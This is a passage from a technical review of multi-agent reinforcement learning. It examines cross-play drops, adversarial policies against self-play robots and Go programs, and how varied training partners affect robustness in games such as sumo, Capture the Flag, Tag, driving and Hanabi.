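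One likely reason is that the 2020 agents began by imitating agents that another team had already trained, and then trained for 50 iterations of the new programme. The finished agents from the five methods scored only 53 to 55 percent against a field that included earlier versions of all the agents, while the best soccer agents scored 78 percent by the same measure. The sumo ants seem to have improved little on their starting point, so the choice of opponents had little chance to make a difference.

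The near-even scores are also weak evidence about co-adaptation because each is an average over several runs, so strong wins in some pairings could cancel strong losses in others. The narrow margins of error, which Zhong and colleagues estimated from the runs, suggest that this did not happen on a large scale. But the common starting point could also explain the narrow margins, since agents that all began by imitating the same experts are likely to play alike. Frequent draws would have a similar effect, because they pull every score towards 50 percent.

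The rewards also differed from those in the 2017 games. A draw gave both agents zero, and Zhong and colleagues made the game zero-sum by subtracting each ant's extra rewards, such as those for movement, from the other's. Their ants therefore no longer shared an incentive to avoid draws. The comparison used only four runs of each older method and two of each population method, though each population run produced four or eight agents.

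### Robots against their own past in 2026

Researchers still use such games to train robots. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, trained agents by self-play in games including ant sumo and humanoid boxing. They wanted to produce a small set of movements that a person could control with a few buttons. One network learns the movements, and a second chooses between them during a match. In training, the opponent is the latest saved version of the agent 60 to 80 percent of the time and an older version otherwise.

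Rho and colleagues tested the final agents from three runs against versions saved throughout training, in 1,000 games per pairing. The final agents won or drew more than half of their games against every version. The researchers conclude that training improved the agents against the whole pool of opponents instead of overfitting them to one.

That conclusion is about earlier versions of the agent, which it had trained against, so beating them doesn't show that it could beat an unfamiliar opponent. The standard is also lenient, because an agent that drew 60 percent of its games and lost the rest would meet it.

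Matches against people are a better test of unfamiliar opponents. Four people each played five games of ant sumo against the final agent and together won only two of the twenty, so the agent evidently coped with opponents whose decisions it had not seen in training. But the system lets people take control through the same learned movements that the agent uses. If the players did this, only their choice of movements was new to the agent, whereas an ant from another training run would also move differently.

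## Robots that cope with unfamiliar opponents but lose to one trained against them

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Policies* that the robots Bansal and colleagues released were easy to beat. Gleave's team froze each robot and trained a new opponent, an adversary, solely to defeat it. In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86 percent of its games against the runner without ever standing up, compared with 47 percent for the blocker that had trained with the runner.

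In the version published in 2020, Gleave and colleagues distinguish this failure from the one Lanctot and colleagues found in laser tag, where agents can become tightly coupled to their training partners. Gleave and colleagues write that the robots "win against a range of opponents, and so are not coupled in this way". If that is right, an agent can cope with unfamiliar opponents and still have a large weakness. The released robots allow a partial check of this claim, because most of the games have robots trained from several seeds.

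### The released robots against one another

Gleave and colleagues played the released robots against one another for 1,000 games per pairing, so each win rate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

| Game | Seeds | Same-seed pairings | Different-seed pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Sumo Humans | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Sumo Ants | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 1 | 1 | 0 |

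Unlike Lanctot and colleagues, they don't average the same-seed and different-seed pairings separately. In sumo, those averages would be almost useless for measuring co-adaptation. Each seed has one robot that can take either side, so in a same-seed match a robot plays its own copy. Wins and losses cancel out in both averages, as in any symmetric contest, so a lower average between seeds would only mean more draws. Ants draw particularly often. According to *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022), a later study of attacks on the same robots, an ant has a good chance of a draw if it just jumps to the ground without touching its opponent.

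In Kick and Defend, which has separate kickers and goalies, whatever one side loses on average the other gains, apart from any draws. Single pairings are more informative, and one in Sumo Humans shows a clear drop. The adversary there won 62 percent of its bouts against the robot from seed 2, less than the best released robot did. The slides by Gleave and colleagues give 71 percent for a released opponent and 63 percent for the adversary, evidently against the same robot. A copy of robot 2 can't beat it more than half the time, so the released opponent must come from another seed, apparently seed 3. Robot 2 therefore won at most 29 percent of its bouts against that opponent. Counting a draw as half a win, it scored at least 21 percentage points less than the even result it gets against its own copy.

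Robot 3 may be the better wrestler, so the result doesn't prove that robot 2 had co-adapted. But the result fits poorly with the claim that the victims win against a range of opponents. In an interview with Filan (2020), Gleave said that the released sumo robots had quite different win rates against each other.

The kicker in the slides lost 80 percent of its penalties to a normal goalie that seems to be its own training partner. Gleave and colleagues generally compare a victim with whichever released opponent does best against it. If they did so here, this kicker scored at least as often against the goalies from the other two seeds, so its performance did not drop against them. That agrees with their claim about coupling, although the kicker lost most of its penalties even to the normal goalie.

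You Shall Not Pass has the most striking adversary but only one released pair of robots, so nobody can use them to check whether the runner copes with a blocker from another training run. The runner's other opponents in the main comparison were a blocker that moved at random and one that didn't move.

A good record against unfamiliar opponents would be weak evidence that a robot had not co-adapted with its training partner, because the robot is unfamiliar to those opponents too. If two wrestlers have each learned to beat only their own training partner, one may still win most of the bouts between them. The comparison with laser tag is also loose, because in laser tag both agents' scores could fall at once.

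### How the adversaries trained

Because the victim is frozen, the adversary has an ordinary single-agent learning problem, like each new policy in PSRO. It has the same body and possible movements as a normal opponent. It receives a positive reward at the end if it wins and a negative one if it loses or draws. Gleave and colleagues gave it no access to the victim's network and no early reward for standing or walking. Gleave told Filan that he hadn't expected this to work, since an untrained adversary would have to beat a skilled opponent before it got any positive reward.

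Each adversary trained with PPO for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. That is 1.5 to 2.9 percent of the 680 to 1,360 million steps used to train the victims. The researchers trained five adversaries per victim and kept the best. This would overstate how well a typical adversary performs, but it is the right choice for measuring exploitability, which depends on the strongest opponent.

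| Victim | Normal opponent's wins | Adversary's wins | Random or motionless opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass, runner | 47% | 86% | under 1% |
| Kick and Defend, kicker in the slides | 80% | 93% | 30–50% |
| Sumo Humans, robot 1 | not stated in the text | 88% | under 1% |
| Sumo Humans, robot 2 | 71% | 62% | under 1% |
| Sumo Humans, robot 3 | above 45% | 45% | under 1% |

The range for Kick and Defend covers all its victims together. Kickers often miss even when the goalie does nothing useful, which accounts for part of the adversary's 93 percent. Gleave and colleagues attacked only the kickers in their final experiments. A goalie can win by making the kicker fail, but an adversarial kicker would have to disrupt the goalie and then score.

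The adversary in You Shall Not Pass gains 39 points over the normal blocker, so the runner and the normal blocker were not in equilibrium. This doesn't show how much of the gain comes from weaknesses in the runner, because the two roles are different and the game's value is unknown. Even a perfect runner might lose more than half the time. In sumo, the value is an even result. Robot 1 won at most 12 percent of its bouts against the adversary, so its exploitability is at least 38 points.

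Matches against the adversary show that robot 2 is exploitable by at least 12 points, while matches against an ordinary robot from another seed show at least 21. Cross-play found a larger weakness here than the attack did, though a stronger attack might have found more. *Imitating Opponent to Win* reports that adversaries using a learned imitation of the victim had significantly higher win rates than earlier attacks in Sumo Humans and Kick and Defend.

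Sumo adversaries can't lie down, because a fallen wrestler loses. The one trained against robot 1 kneels in the middle of the ring, and in 88 percent of bouts robot 1 falls over while trying to tackle it. The original 2017 rules counted a fall before any contact as a draw, but Gleave and colleagues counted it as a defeat, so some of the 88 percent might have been draws under the original rules. The change is less unfair to robot 1 than it looks, because the original rewards punished a draw as heavily as a defeat, which gave robot 1 a strong incentive to learn to stay up.

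The attack did badly in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an adversary has less influence there because its position supplies only 15 of the victim's input numbers, compared with 24 for humanoids. But Gleave acknowledged to Filan that a four-legged ant is also much more stable than a humanoid. Filan proposed having an ant attack a humanoid to tell the two explanations apart.

### Unfamiliar behaviour and harmful behaviour

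Blockers that move randomly or stay motionless also behave unlike the standing blockers the runner trained against, yet they win less than 1 percent of the time, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain why the runner loses to the adversary. The adversary's movements look random to a person, but it has found particular ones that make the runner fall.

Gleave and colleagues then replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with fixed values typical of the start of a game, leaving its network unchanged. This masked runner won 99 percent of its games against the adversary, so the adversary beats the normal runner through what that runner observes, not by physically stopping it. Against the normal blocker, the masked runner won only 22 percent, because it couldn't react to an opponent that was trying to block it.

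These results form a cycle. The adversary beats the normal runner, which narrowly beats the normal blocker, which beats the masked runner, which beats the adversary.

Gleave's best guess, he told Filan, is that the victims learned to react to details that were useful against their training partners. A kicker might use the position of the goalie's limbs to predict which way it will dive, and step the other way. An adversary could then twist its limbs into an extreme position and make the kicker take such a large step that it loses its balance. This habit would help against any goalie that dives normally, including one from another training run.

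The researchers also recorded the activations in each victim's network, meaning the outputs of its internal units, while the victim played a normal opponent from its own seed. They fitted a statistical model to these activations and used it to estimate how typical the victim's activations were against other opponents. The activations were least typical against the adversary, but only slightly more typical against the random opponent. Since the random opponent hardly ever won in sumo or You Shall Not Pass, unusual activations alone evidently don't cause a defeat.

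The same measurement shows how unfamiliar the opponents from other seeds were. In Kick and Defend, the victim's activations against goalies from other seeds were almost as typical as those in new recordings with its own partner. In Sumo Humans, robots from other seeds produced activations as untypical as a random opponent's. The unfamiliar goalies were apparently much like the penalty takers' own partners, so coping with them was a mild test. The humanoid wrestlers faced a harder test, and robot 2 did badly in it.

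### Why strangers can miss a large weakness

Agents from other runs start with different random weights, but they get the same rewards for standing and moving, then practise against opponents trained the same way. They tend to become upright, competent players. A blocker that lies on the floor would earn little reward early in that training, so running more seeds is unlikely to produce one.

The normal opponents were also unlikely to find the weakness through small improvements. Gleave told Filan that the team had tried starting the attack's training from a normal opponent instead of from random weights. This opponent already won many of its games, which should have given it a head start, but it didn't improve. The pair seems to have reached a local equilibrium, in which small changes don't help even though a very different policy would. Neither agent is then trained to fix the weakness,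 because the other never exploits it.

Gleave described to Filan an extreme case in which an optimal policy is modified to resign when it detects one particular opponent. The policy would play as well as before against everyone else, and even a table with thousands of agents would probably not include that opponent. But it would lose every game to an adversary that triggered the detector. Gleave recommended playing different seeds against each other as a partial check, since a cycle among them is a reason for concern, but said this could offer no guarantee.

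*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports a real example from Go. Its adversary won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, which was searching far enough ahead to play at a superhuman level. Amateurs beat the adversary easily, including Tony Wang, a novice on the research team whose win appears in the project's *Human games*. The versions of KataGo that lost to the adversary could beat top professionals, who learned the game in an entirely different way. Two years earlier, Gleave had told Filan that he expected search to make such attacks much harder.

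An agent from another training run may have the same weakness. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that its adversary won 3.5 percent of games against ELF OpenGo, a separate superhuman program, without any training against it. That rate is low, but the adversary loses to novices, so it should hardly win at all against such a program. *Human games* mentions, though, that the adversary transfers poorly to other saved versions of KataGo. The weakness seems to be partly shared by several programs and partly specific to one version. Games between the programs could easily fail to reveal the shared part, since none of them plays like the adversary.

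### One narrowness or two separate problems

Gleave and colleagues' distinction is basically sensible. The laser-tag agents failed against ordinary agents from their own training programme, which anyone deploying them would soon encounter, while the runner fails against a blocker that someone had to search for.

The two failures may also differ only in degree, since all of these agents trained against a small range of opponents. In laser tag, an opponent trained from another seed was often enough to take an agent outside that range, while for the runner it may take a blocker writhing on the floor. Gleave and colleagues partly share this view, since they write that self-play trains robustness only in a small region of possible policies. They propose a growing and varied pool of opponents as a remedy, similar to what Lanctot and colleagues used in laser tag.

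When only one agent can win, a bad loss to an unfamiliar opponent already exposes a weakness. The disagreement is therefore about causes, particularly whether training against a wider range of opponents would prevent both these losses and losses to opponents trained specifically to beat the agent.

An attempt to repair the runner gives some support to both sides. Gleave and colleagues trained it further against the adversary, whose win rate fell from 86 to about 10 percent. But a new adversary trained against the repaired runner won 88 percent of the time. The runner also lost its ability to play against the normal blocker unless the researchers mixed both opponents into its training. Even then, the normal blocker won 57 percent of the time, compared with a baseline of 48 percent in this test. The runner had learned to handle the opponents it practised against and little more, as one would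 expect if narrow training were the whole problem. However, the new adversaries won differently, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. The repair seems to have removed the original confusion, and the remaining weakness may have more to do with balance and footwork than with unfamiliar opponents.

*VGC-Bench* (2025) varies the range of training more directly, in competitive Pokémon battles. Its agents trained with 1, 3, 10 or 30 teams of Pokémon. With one team, the results formed a cycle:

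- An agent trained by fictitious play beat another that had first imitated human players, by 83 games to 17.
- That second agent beat one trained by double oracle, also by 83 to 17.
- The double-oracle agent beat the first one by 62 to 38.

As the number of teams increased, the results came closer to a consistent ranking. This fits the idea that varied training leaves fewer specialised weaknesses. But the agents trained with more teams also used more teams in the test, so a trick that worked against one team would have affected fewer games even if the agents were just as specialised. The comparison is also between training methods, not between seeds of the same method.

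A decisive experiment would train several seeds at each of several levels of opponent variety, with the same total amount of training. Researchers would then measure how each agent performs against agents from other runs, and how often a new adversary beats it after training against it with a fixed budget. If both weaknesses come from the same narrow training, both should shrink as variety increases. If more variety helped agents against unfamiliar opponents but new adversaries still won about as often, the two problems would need separate remedies.

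The agents would need roughly equal general skill, because a better wrestler should lose less to everyone. Researchers could match them by their scores against a common set of opponents that none had trained with. Testing each adversary against victims from the other seeds would also help. If an adversary beat them all, the weakness would come from something the runs share, and could not be an adaptation to one partner. If it beat only its own victim, the weakness would depend on how that run happened to develop, as co-adaptation does.

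## Team games: unfamiliar teammates and unfamiliar opponents

In a team game, an agent can have unfamiliar teammates, unfamiliar opponents or both. Suppose an agent wins half of its two-against-two matches in training, but only 30 percent when it joins a teammate from a second training run against two opponents from a third. It may be failing to cooperate with the new teammate or to cope with the new opponents, and it is impossible to tell which from the win rate alone.

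Failures with unfamiliar teammates and losses to unfamiliar opponents need different explanations. If only one team can win, a bad loss to new opponents shows a weakness in the losing team. Teammates share a goal, so they can fail just because they learned different conventions, like two players who pull different levers.

### Changing one side at a time

A researcher can separate the two causes by training several runs and changing one side at a time. The letters in the table show which run each player comes from.

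| What is new to the agent from run A | Its team | Opposing team |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A and A | A and A |
| Opponents | A and A | B and B |
| Teammate | A and B | A and A |
| Both | A and B | C and C |

Averaging win rates over many runs can measure the effect of new teammates but not of new opponents. In a symmetric game, the average win rate in matches between unmixed teams is always 50 percent, because their wins and losses cancel out. Results between mixed and unmixed teams don't cancel this way, so if mixing hurts performance, the mixed teams will win less than half of those matches.

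The third row is harder to interpret because the newcomer from run B faces unfamiliar opponents as well as having an unfamiliar teammate. A fairer test uses opponents that neither teammate has faced. Suppose two agents from run A win 60 percent of their matches against a team from run C, and two agents from run B win 50 percent. If only individual skill mattered, a mixed team of A and B should win about 55 percent. If it wins 35 percent, pairing agents from different runs accounts for roughly 20 points of lost win rate. The estimate is rough because one weak player can lower a team's win rate by more than this averaging assumes.

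To test a team against unfamiliar opponents, a researcher can freeze the opposing team and record only the tested team's results. That team's average score can then fall when a different frozen opponent replaces the first.

### Capture the Flag with populations of one to sixteen

In *Quantifying Environment and Population Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) changed only the opponents. In their gridworld version of Capture the Flag, two teams of two each try to carry the other team's flag back to their own base. A player tagged three times by opponents is out for 20 steps. The team with more captures after 2,400 steps wins.

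The researchers trained agents in populations, groups that learn together in one run. Each training episode used four players drawn at random from the population, with repeats allowed. An agent in a population of one therefore played with and against copies of itself, while an agent in a population of sixteen mostly met different agents on both sides. They trained five populations of each size, each on a single map. Every agent received 3 billion steps of training, so larger populations had more experience in total but not per agent.

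To check whether larger populations behaved more diversely, McKee and colleagues introduced a measure, expected action variation, that estimates how likely two randomly chosen agents are to act differently in the same situation. They present each agent with the same set of situations, record the probability it gives to each action, and average the differences over all situations and pairs of agents. Two agents with identical probabilities score 0 even if both act at random, so the measure reflects differences between policies, not the randomness within them. It also counts differences that don't affect the result, such as whether an agent passes a wall on the left or the right.

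To measure playing strength, they matched two agents from one population against two from another, with 100 matches per pairing, and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system chess players use. A team rated d points above another has an expected win rate, counting a draw as half a win, of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The last column of the table applies this formula to the published ratings.

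| Population size | Expected action variation | Elo rating | Implied win rate against a population of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 751 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 936 | 74% |
| 4 | 0.34 | 1042 | 84% |
| 8 | 0.44 | 1123 | 89% |
| 16 | 0.48 | 1145 | 91% |

Most of the benefit comes while the population is still small. Going from one agent to two adds 185 Elo points, while going from eight to sixteen adds 22, which implies that the larger population has a win rate of only 53 percent against the smaller one. Elo ratings place all the populations in a single ranking, though, so they would not show any cycle among them.

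The increase in diversity is statistically significant according to an analysis of variance, which tests whether groups differ by more than chance would produce (F(4, 20) = 634.6, p ≈ 4 × 10⁻²⁰). The F value is so large partly because populations of one all score exactly 0, as they have no second agent to compare. But the larger populations also differ from one another, and even the small increase from 0.44 to 0.48 has a p-value of 0.015.

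McKee and colleagues count Capture the Flag among the games in which diverse training helped, but they report no significance test for its win rates. They report one for Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, where the average reward rose from 199.5 with a training population of one agent to 302.9 with eight (p = 0.008). Population size made no significant difference in their other two games. In one, six players harvest apples that regrow more slowly when few are left nearby. In the other, eight players travel to assigned destinations without colliding.

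This resembles the 2017 results, in which changing partners mattered in laser tag but hardly at all when agents collected apples or walked to a destination. The evidence for no effect is weaker for the apple game, because rewards varied by about 30 points between the five runs of each size, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. In *Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization* (2024), Chen, Tang and colleagues later proposed a measure of how strongly agents influence one another in a given scenario. They report that it predicts where training with varied co-players will help most.

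The Capture the Flag ratings don't measure a cross-play drop. Populations played each other on maps that both had trained on, and only runs with the same run number shared a map, so two populations of equal size apparently never met. The ratings therefore compare population sizes, not runs that differ only in their seed. No agent had to play with a teammate from another population, either.

The training also varied teammates and opponents together, so an agent from a population of sixteen may win because it has met many kinds of opponent or because it has learned not to rely on one teammate's habits. To separate these explanations, researchers could train some agents with copies of themselves as teammates against varied opponents, and others with varied teammates against copies of themselves. Lowe and colleagues had already come close to the first condition in 2017 by using matching sub-policies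 for agents on the same side.

### Unfamiliar maps with familiar players

In a second experiment, McKee and colleagues varied the number of training maps and kept the population size at one. Agents trained on between 1 and 10,000 randomly generated maps, with nine runs for each number of maps, and then played on 100 new maps. The reward columns show an agent's average reward when it played only with and against copies of itself. The Elo columns come from matches between populations.

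| Training maps | Reward on training maps | Reward on new maps | Elo on a training map | Elo on new maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 213.6 | 3.0 | 604 | 258 |
| 10 | 222.1 | 45.0 | 882 | 773 |
| 100 | 174.4 | 128.8 | 1245 | 1248 |
| 1,000 | 159.0 | 147.7 | 1142 | 1349 |
| 10,000 | 161.7 | 150.5 | 1124 | 1369 |

Agents trained on one map lost almost 99 percent of their reward on new maps, even though every player was a copy of the same agent. With 1,000 or more training maps, the gap between old and new maps shrank to about 11 points, and the number of maps had a significant effect on the gap (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶). Tests with strangers on an unfamiliar map therefore need a comparison with the agents' usual partners on the same map, or the map's effect will look like a cross-play drop.

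Self-play rewards and ratings give different rankings of the agents on their training maps. Agents trained on one map earned more in self-play than agents trained on 100, but the ratings imply that the agents trained on 100 maps would win about 98 percent of matches between the two groups, even on the only map the other agents had trained on. This may be partly because players earn points for captures, tags and picking up flags but lose none when opponents score. Two teams that defend badly can therefore both earn high rewards, much as laser-tag partners could both gain from frequent tags.

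But the reward averages also cover different maps, and they varied widely between runs that trained on one map (a standard deviation of 165). McKee and colleagues suggest that agents struggle to learn on a single large map where rewards are rare, so some of the losing agents may have been poor players rather than good players that had overfitted.

### Two chasers and a runner

*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varies teammates and opponents separately. In its version of Tag, two chasers pursue a runner around two obstacles for 100 steps, and both chasers receive 1 point whenever either touches the runner. The researchers trained the runner first and froze it, so the chasers faced a purely cooperative problem. They then trained 30 pairs of chasers with each of two methods, for about 30 million steps per run.

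The baseline is independent PPO (IPPO), in which each of the two chasers learns separately with PPO. The proposed method is strategically risk-averse policy optimization (SRPO). The researchers paired chasers from all 60 runs in one 60-by-60 table, with 100 episodes per cell, and repeated the evaluation with a runner that no chaser had trained against. With the familiar runner, the off-diagonal cells show the effect of a new teammate alone. With the new runner, the diagonal cells show the effect of a new opponent alone, and the off-diagonal cells show the effect of both changes together.

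SRPO is meant to prevent free-riding, in which one agent leaves the work to its partner. Qu and colleagues illustrate free-riding with a two-player game in which each player chooses whether to work. Both receive 1 if at least one of them works, but a player who works loses 0.4. If a player's partner works 90 percent of the time, resting earns an average of 0.9 and working earns 0.6, so an ordinary learner rests. It then does badly when paired with another agent that rests.

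An SRPO agent prepares for a partner that behaves worse than its current one. Leaving out a term that keeps the policy somewhat random, it maximizes

the minimum over p of [expected return with partner policy p + (1/τ) × KL(p, q)]

where q is the partner's actual policy, p is an imagined replacement, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p departs from q. The number τ sets the degree of risk aversion. A small τ makes departures expensive, so the agent expects its partner to behave much as it does now. A large τ allows for a much less helpful partner.

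In the small game, replacing a partner that works 90 percent of the time with one that never works gives a divergence of ln(10), or about 2.3. At τ = 10, the added term is 0.23, so resting is worth about 0.23 in the worst case. Working is still worth 0.6, so the risk-averse player works. At τ = 1, the most damaging replacement is much closer to the real partner, and resting is still worth about 0.84.

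Finding the worst replacement exactly would take too long in Tag, so each chaser trains with a second network that acts as its teammate. This network is trained to lower the chaser's return while staying close to the real teammate's behaviour. Qu and colleagues set τ to 10 and gave both methods the same number of steps.

IPPO chasers scored well with their own partners against the familiar runner. With unfamiliar teammates, their average score fell sharply and scores varied much more from pair to pair. Their average also fell sharply against the new runner. SRPO chasers scored slightly less than IPPO chasers in the training conditions but lost almost nothing in either test. They also outscored IPPO chasers with unfamiliar teammates, so their small drop doesn't just reflect uniformly poor play. The study plots the drops without listing their values, so the exact size of the difference between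 the methods is unclear.

The tables for IPPO show a checkerboard pattern, which Qu and colleagues attribute to free-riding. If one chaser in every run does most of the chasing, and chance decides which one, about a quarter of the pairs from different runs will contain two free-riders and another quarter will contain two workers. The drop in cross-play performance would then come from one agent's lack of effort or skill, which its training partner had masked, and could occur even if the two runs followed the same conventions.

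Free-riding is a less obvious explanation in Tag than in the small game. Qu and colleagues prove that enough risk aversion limits free-riding in symmetric two-player games where effort reduces a player's own reward. Their cooking game penalizes agents for moving, but they describe no such penalty in Tag, so a chaser avoids no penalty by staying idle. The idle chaser may have stopped improving because its partner already caught the runner often enough, leaving it little to learn from. The distance each chaser travels and the number of times it touches the runner would show how unevenly they share the work.

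The result with the new runner is also harder to explain than the one with new teammates. SRPO varies only the teammate during training, so its objective doesn't directly prepare a chaser for a different runner. Two active chasers may make a team less dependent on one learned route, or the changing teammate may lead the runner into more varied positions. A tougher runner would lower any team's score, but SRPO's small drop suggests that this one was not much harder to catch. Testing several new runners would show whether the advantage is general.

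### When a whole team settles on a poor plan

Agents can also coordinate well with their teammates and still follow a bad plan. In *Fictitious Cross-Play*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of equilibrium in games between two teams. In a local equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its policy alone. In a global equilibrium, no team can gain even if all its members change their policies together. Every global equilibrium is also local, but a local one may leave a team vulnerable to opponents who change their policies together.

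Their simplest example is rock-paper-scissors for two teams of two. Each player chooses 0 or 1. A team plays rock if both members choose 0, scissors if both choose 1, and paper if they differ. (The paper's definition swaps scissors and paper, which contradicts its explanation.) Suppose all four players choose 1, so both teams play scissors and every game is a draw. A player who switches to 0 changes its team's move to paper, which loses. Both teammates would have to switch at the same time to win with rock, but ordinary self-play adjusts each player as if its teammate will not change.

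In Xu and colleagues' experiment, self-play and fictitious self-play both got stuck on scissors. If every run did the same, testing with unfamiliar teammates or opponents would not reveal the problem, just as matches between agents that always play rock would not reveal their weakness.

Xu and colleagues prove that a broad class of self-play methods can miss the only global equilibrium in another game, where each of N players per team chooses 0 or 1. If the starting policy is random, the probability of missing it approaches 1 exponentially as N grows.

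Similar behaviour appeared in a three-against-three gridworld battle. Self-play agents stayed at the edge of the map and attacked in their opponents' direction without approaching them. An agent that advanced alone would face three enemies and probably die, but all three could win if they advanced together.

Fictitious Cross-Play, the proposed remedy, trains a main team and a series of counter-teams. Each counter-team starts from scratch or from an early version and learns to beat past versions of the main team. Because these past versions are fixed, the counter-team's members face a purely cooperative problem and are more likely to discover a joint attack. The main team plays against itself in 20 percent of its episodes and against its past versions and the counter-teams in the rest. Despite the method's name, all of these opponents come from the same training run.

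In the battle game, newly trained attackers won much less from these teams than from self-play teams. Estimated exploitability, averaged over three seeds, was 10.62 for these teams and 28.66 for self-play teams. In an 11-a-side football game, the method won more than 94 percent of its matches against unfamiliar opponents, which were the hardest built-in team and a team that had learned by imitation. All the players on the method's side came from its own training.

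A global equilibrium would protect a team against unfamiliar opponents but not necessarily against unfamiliar teammates. If two runs both reach one, their whole teams are interchangeable, like equilibrium policies in a two-player zero-sum game, because each team acts as a single player. This argument doesn't cover a team with one member from each run. In team rock-paper-scissors, one run may play paper by having its first player choose 0 and its second choose 1, while another run does the reverse. Both ways are equally good, but if the first player from one run joins the second player from the other, their choices match and the new team plays rock or scissors instead of paper.

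## Small drops, and the choice of what differs between training runs

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 paired agents from separate training runs and found almost no loss in performance. Their games are cooperative or mixed, so the results don't show how such agents would do against a competitor from another run. The results are more useful for understanding the measure itself, because the size of a drop depends on the training settings and on what a tester allows to differ between runs.

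### Driving agents from five seeds

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, the driving study with five seeds and 25 pairings, presents NOMAD, a method for training simulated cars to drive in a city without using recordings of human drivers there. NOMAD starts with a policy that imitates human driving in one city, such as Boston, then trains it by self-play on a map of another, such as Singapore, where copies of the policy drive every car.

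A car earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. All the cars can succeed in the same episode, so the game is general-sum and the players' interests mostly align. A further penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, keeps the policy close to one that imitates human drivers.

The researchers measured how often a car reaches its destination within a nine-second episode (success) and how closely the driving resembles recorded human driving in that city (realism). They tested 48 checkpoints (policies saved during training) with the best trade-offs between the two, and paired all five seeds at each one. The table shows the checkpoint with the highest self-play success for each pair of cities.

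| Imitated city and new city | Success, same seed | Success, different seeds | Realism, same seed | Realism, different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, then Singapore | 94.3% | 94.3% | 0.758 | 0.758 |
| Singapore, then Boston | 88.5% | 88.2% | 0.729 | 0.727 |
| Singapore, then Pittsburgh | 86.2% | 85.8% | 0.719 | 0.720 |

Pairing different seeds did not lower average success by more than half a percentage point at any of the 48 checkpoints. The runs still varied in quality. At one checkpoint for Boston, the standard deviation of success was 8.9 points across the five seeds in self-play and 5.5 points across pairs from different seeds. The 5.5-point spread is roughly what we would see if each mixed pair scored the average of its two runs' self-play success rates, with no additional drop from mixing them.

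Success may be an insensitive measure here, just as total reward was in gathering. Before self-play, the Boston policy failed in 57.7 percent of Singapore episodes. Failures that involved leaving the road made up 36.0 percent of episodes, and those that involved hitting another vehicle only 3.9 percent. The agents mostly had to learn to follow unfamiliar roads, which doesn't depend on who drives the other cars.

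The researchers credit the small drop to the imitation policy, which keeps all five runs close to the same human style of driving. That is plausible, and they could test it with the five runs they also trained from scratch, without imitation. Those agents reached about 99 percent success but drove less like people. The cross-play tables cover only NOMAD's own agents. If the agents trained from scratch did badly with one another, the explanation would be much stronger.

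The agents succeeded less often when another test replaced the other cars with recordings of human drivers, which follow their original paths whatever the agent does. The researchers suggest that the agents had learned to merge and yield in ways that rely on other cars responding. If so, all five seeds may share this habit, and pairing them with one another can't reveal it. But real drivers would brake or swerve, so the recordings probably exaggerate the problem. The adapted agents still did far better in this test than the policy they started from.

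### A drone team with one substitute

In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, LeRoy and Kolb (2025) replaced one team member with an agent trained with a different algorithm. In their cooperative game, two drones chase moving targets, and two observers make nearby targets visible to the drones. Moving drains a drone's battery, and capturing a target recharges it.

The researchers trained teams in three ways:

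- With IPPO (independent PPO), each of the four agents has its own network.
- With shared PPO, both drones use one policy and both observers use another.
- With rotating teammates, each agent has three policies, trained by three different algorithms, and the programme picks one of them at random for every episode.

In each test episode, a policy trained with DDQN, an algorithm that learns to estimate the value of each action, replaced one randomly chosen team member. The table shows average rewards and standard deviations.

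| Training method | Usual team | One DDQN teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Shared PPO | −4.20 ± 24.71 | 6.00 ± 35.93 |
| IPPO | 125.06 ± 141.62 | 129.38 ± 153.70 |
| Rotating teammates | 153.38 ± 157.39 | 174.52 ± 180.29 |

The IPPO team scored about 4 points more with the substitute, so there is no sign of a drop. But rewards varied so much that a real drop could easily go unnoticed. A researcher would need about 280 episodes with each team for a 20 percent loss to be twice its standard error. LeRoy and Kolb don't state how many episodes they played or how many seeds they trained. Three of the four agents had also trained together, so this is a milder test than combining four agents that all trained separately.

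LeRoy and Kolb argue that an IPPO agent can't come to rely on its teammates' habits because the teammates keep changing as they learn. But the independent learners in the 2017 laser-tag experiment also had a partner that kept changing, and their performance dropped by up to 72 percent. The task is a more likely reason for the small drop. A drone can use a target that any observer reveals, much as an agent in pathfind can work with any partner that reaches its destination.

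They also conclude that IPPO copes with new teammates as well as the rotating method does, because the difference isn't statistically significant. With so much variation, that is weak evidence that the two are equal. The rotating team averaged 35 percent more than the IPPO team when both had the substitute. But the rotating team had trained with DQN, a close relative of DDQN, so the substitute was probably more familiar to it.

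### One training setting in Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints about what to play. They share a score of at most 25. Agents can develop different conventions for what hints mean. One pair might use a hint about colour to mean "play your newest card", while another pair uses it as a warning not to discard.

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, made nearly all of the cross-play drop in Hanabi disappear by changing one number. (A Dec-POMDP is a cooperative game in which each player sees only part of the situation.) The number controls a common part of policy-gradient training, a bonus for entropy:

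entropy = −sum over actions of [probability × log(probability)]

Entropy is zero if an agent always chooses the same action, and highest if it chooses every action equally often. The programme multiplies entropy by a coefficient, α, so a larger α keeps the agent's choices more random during training.

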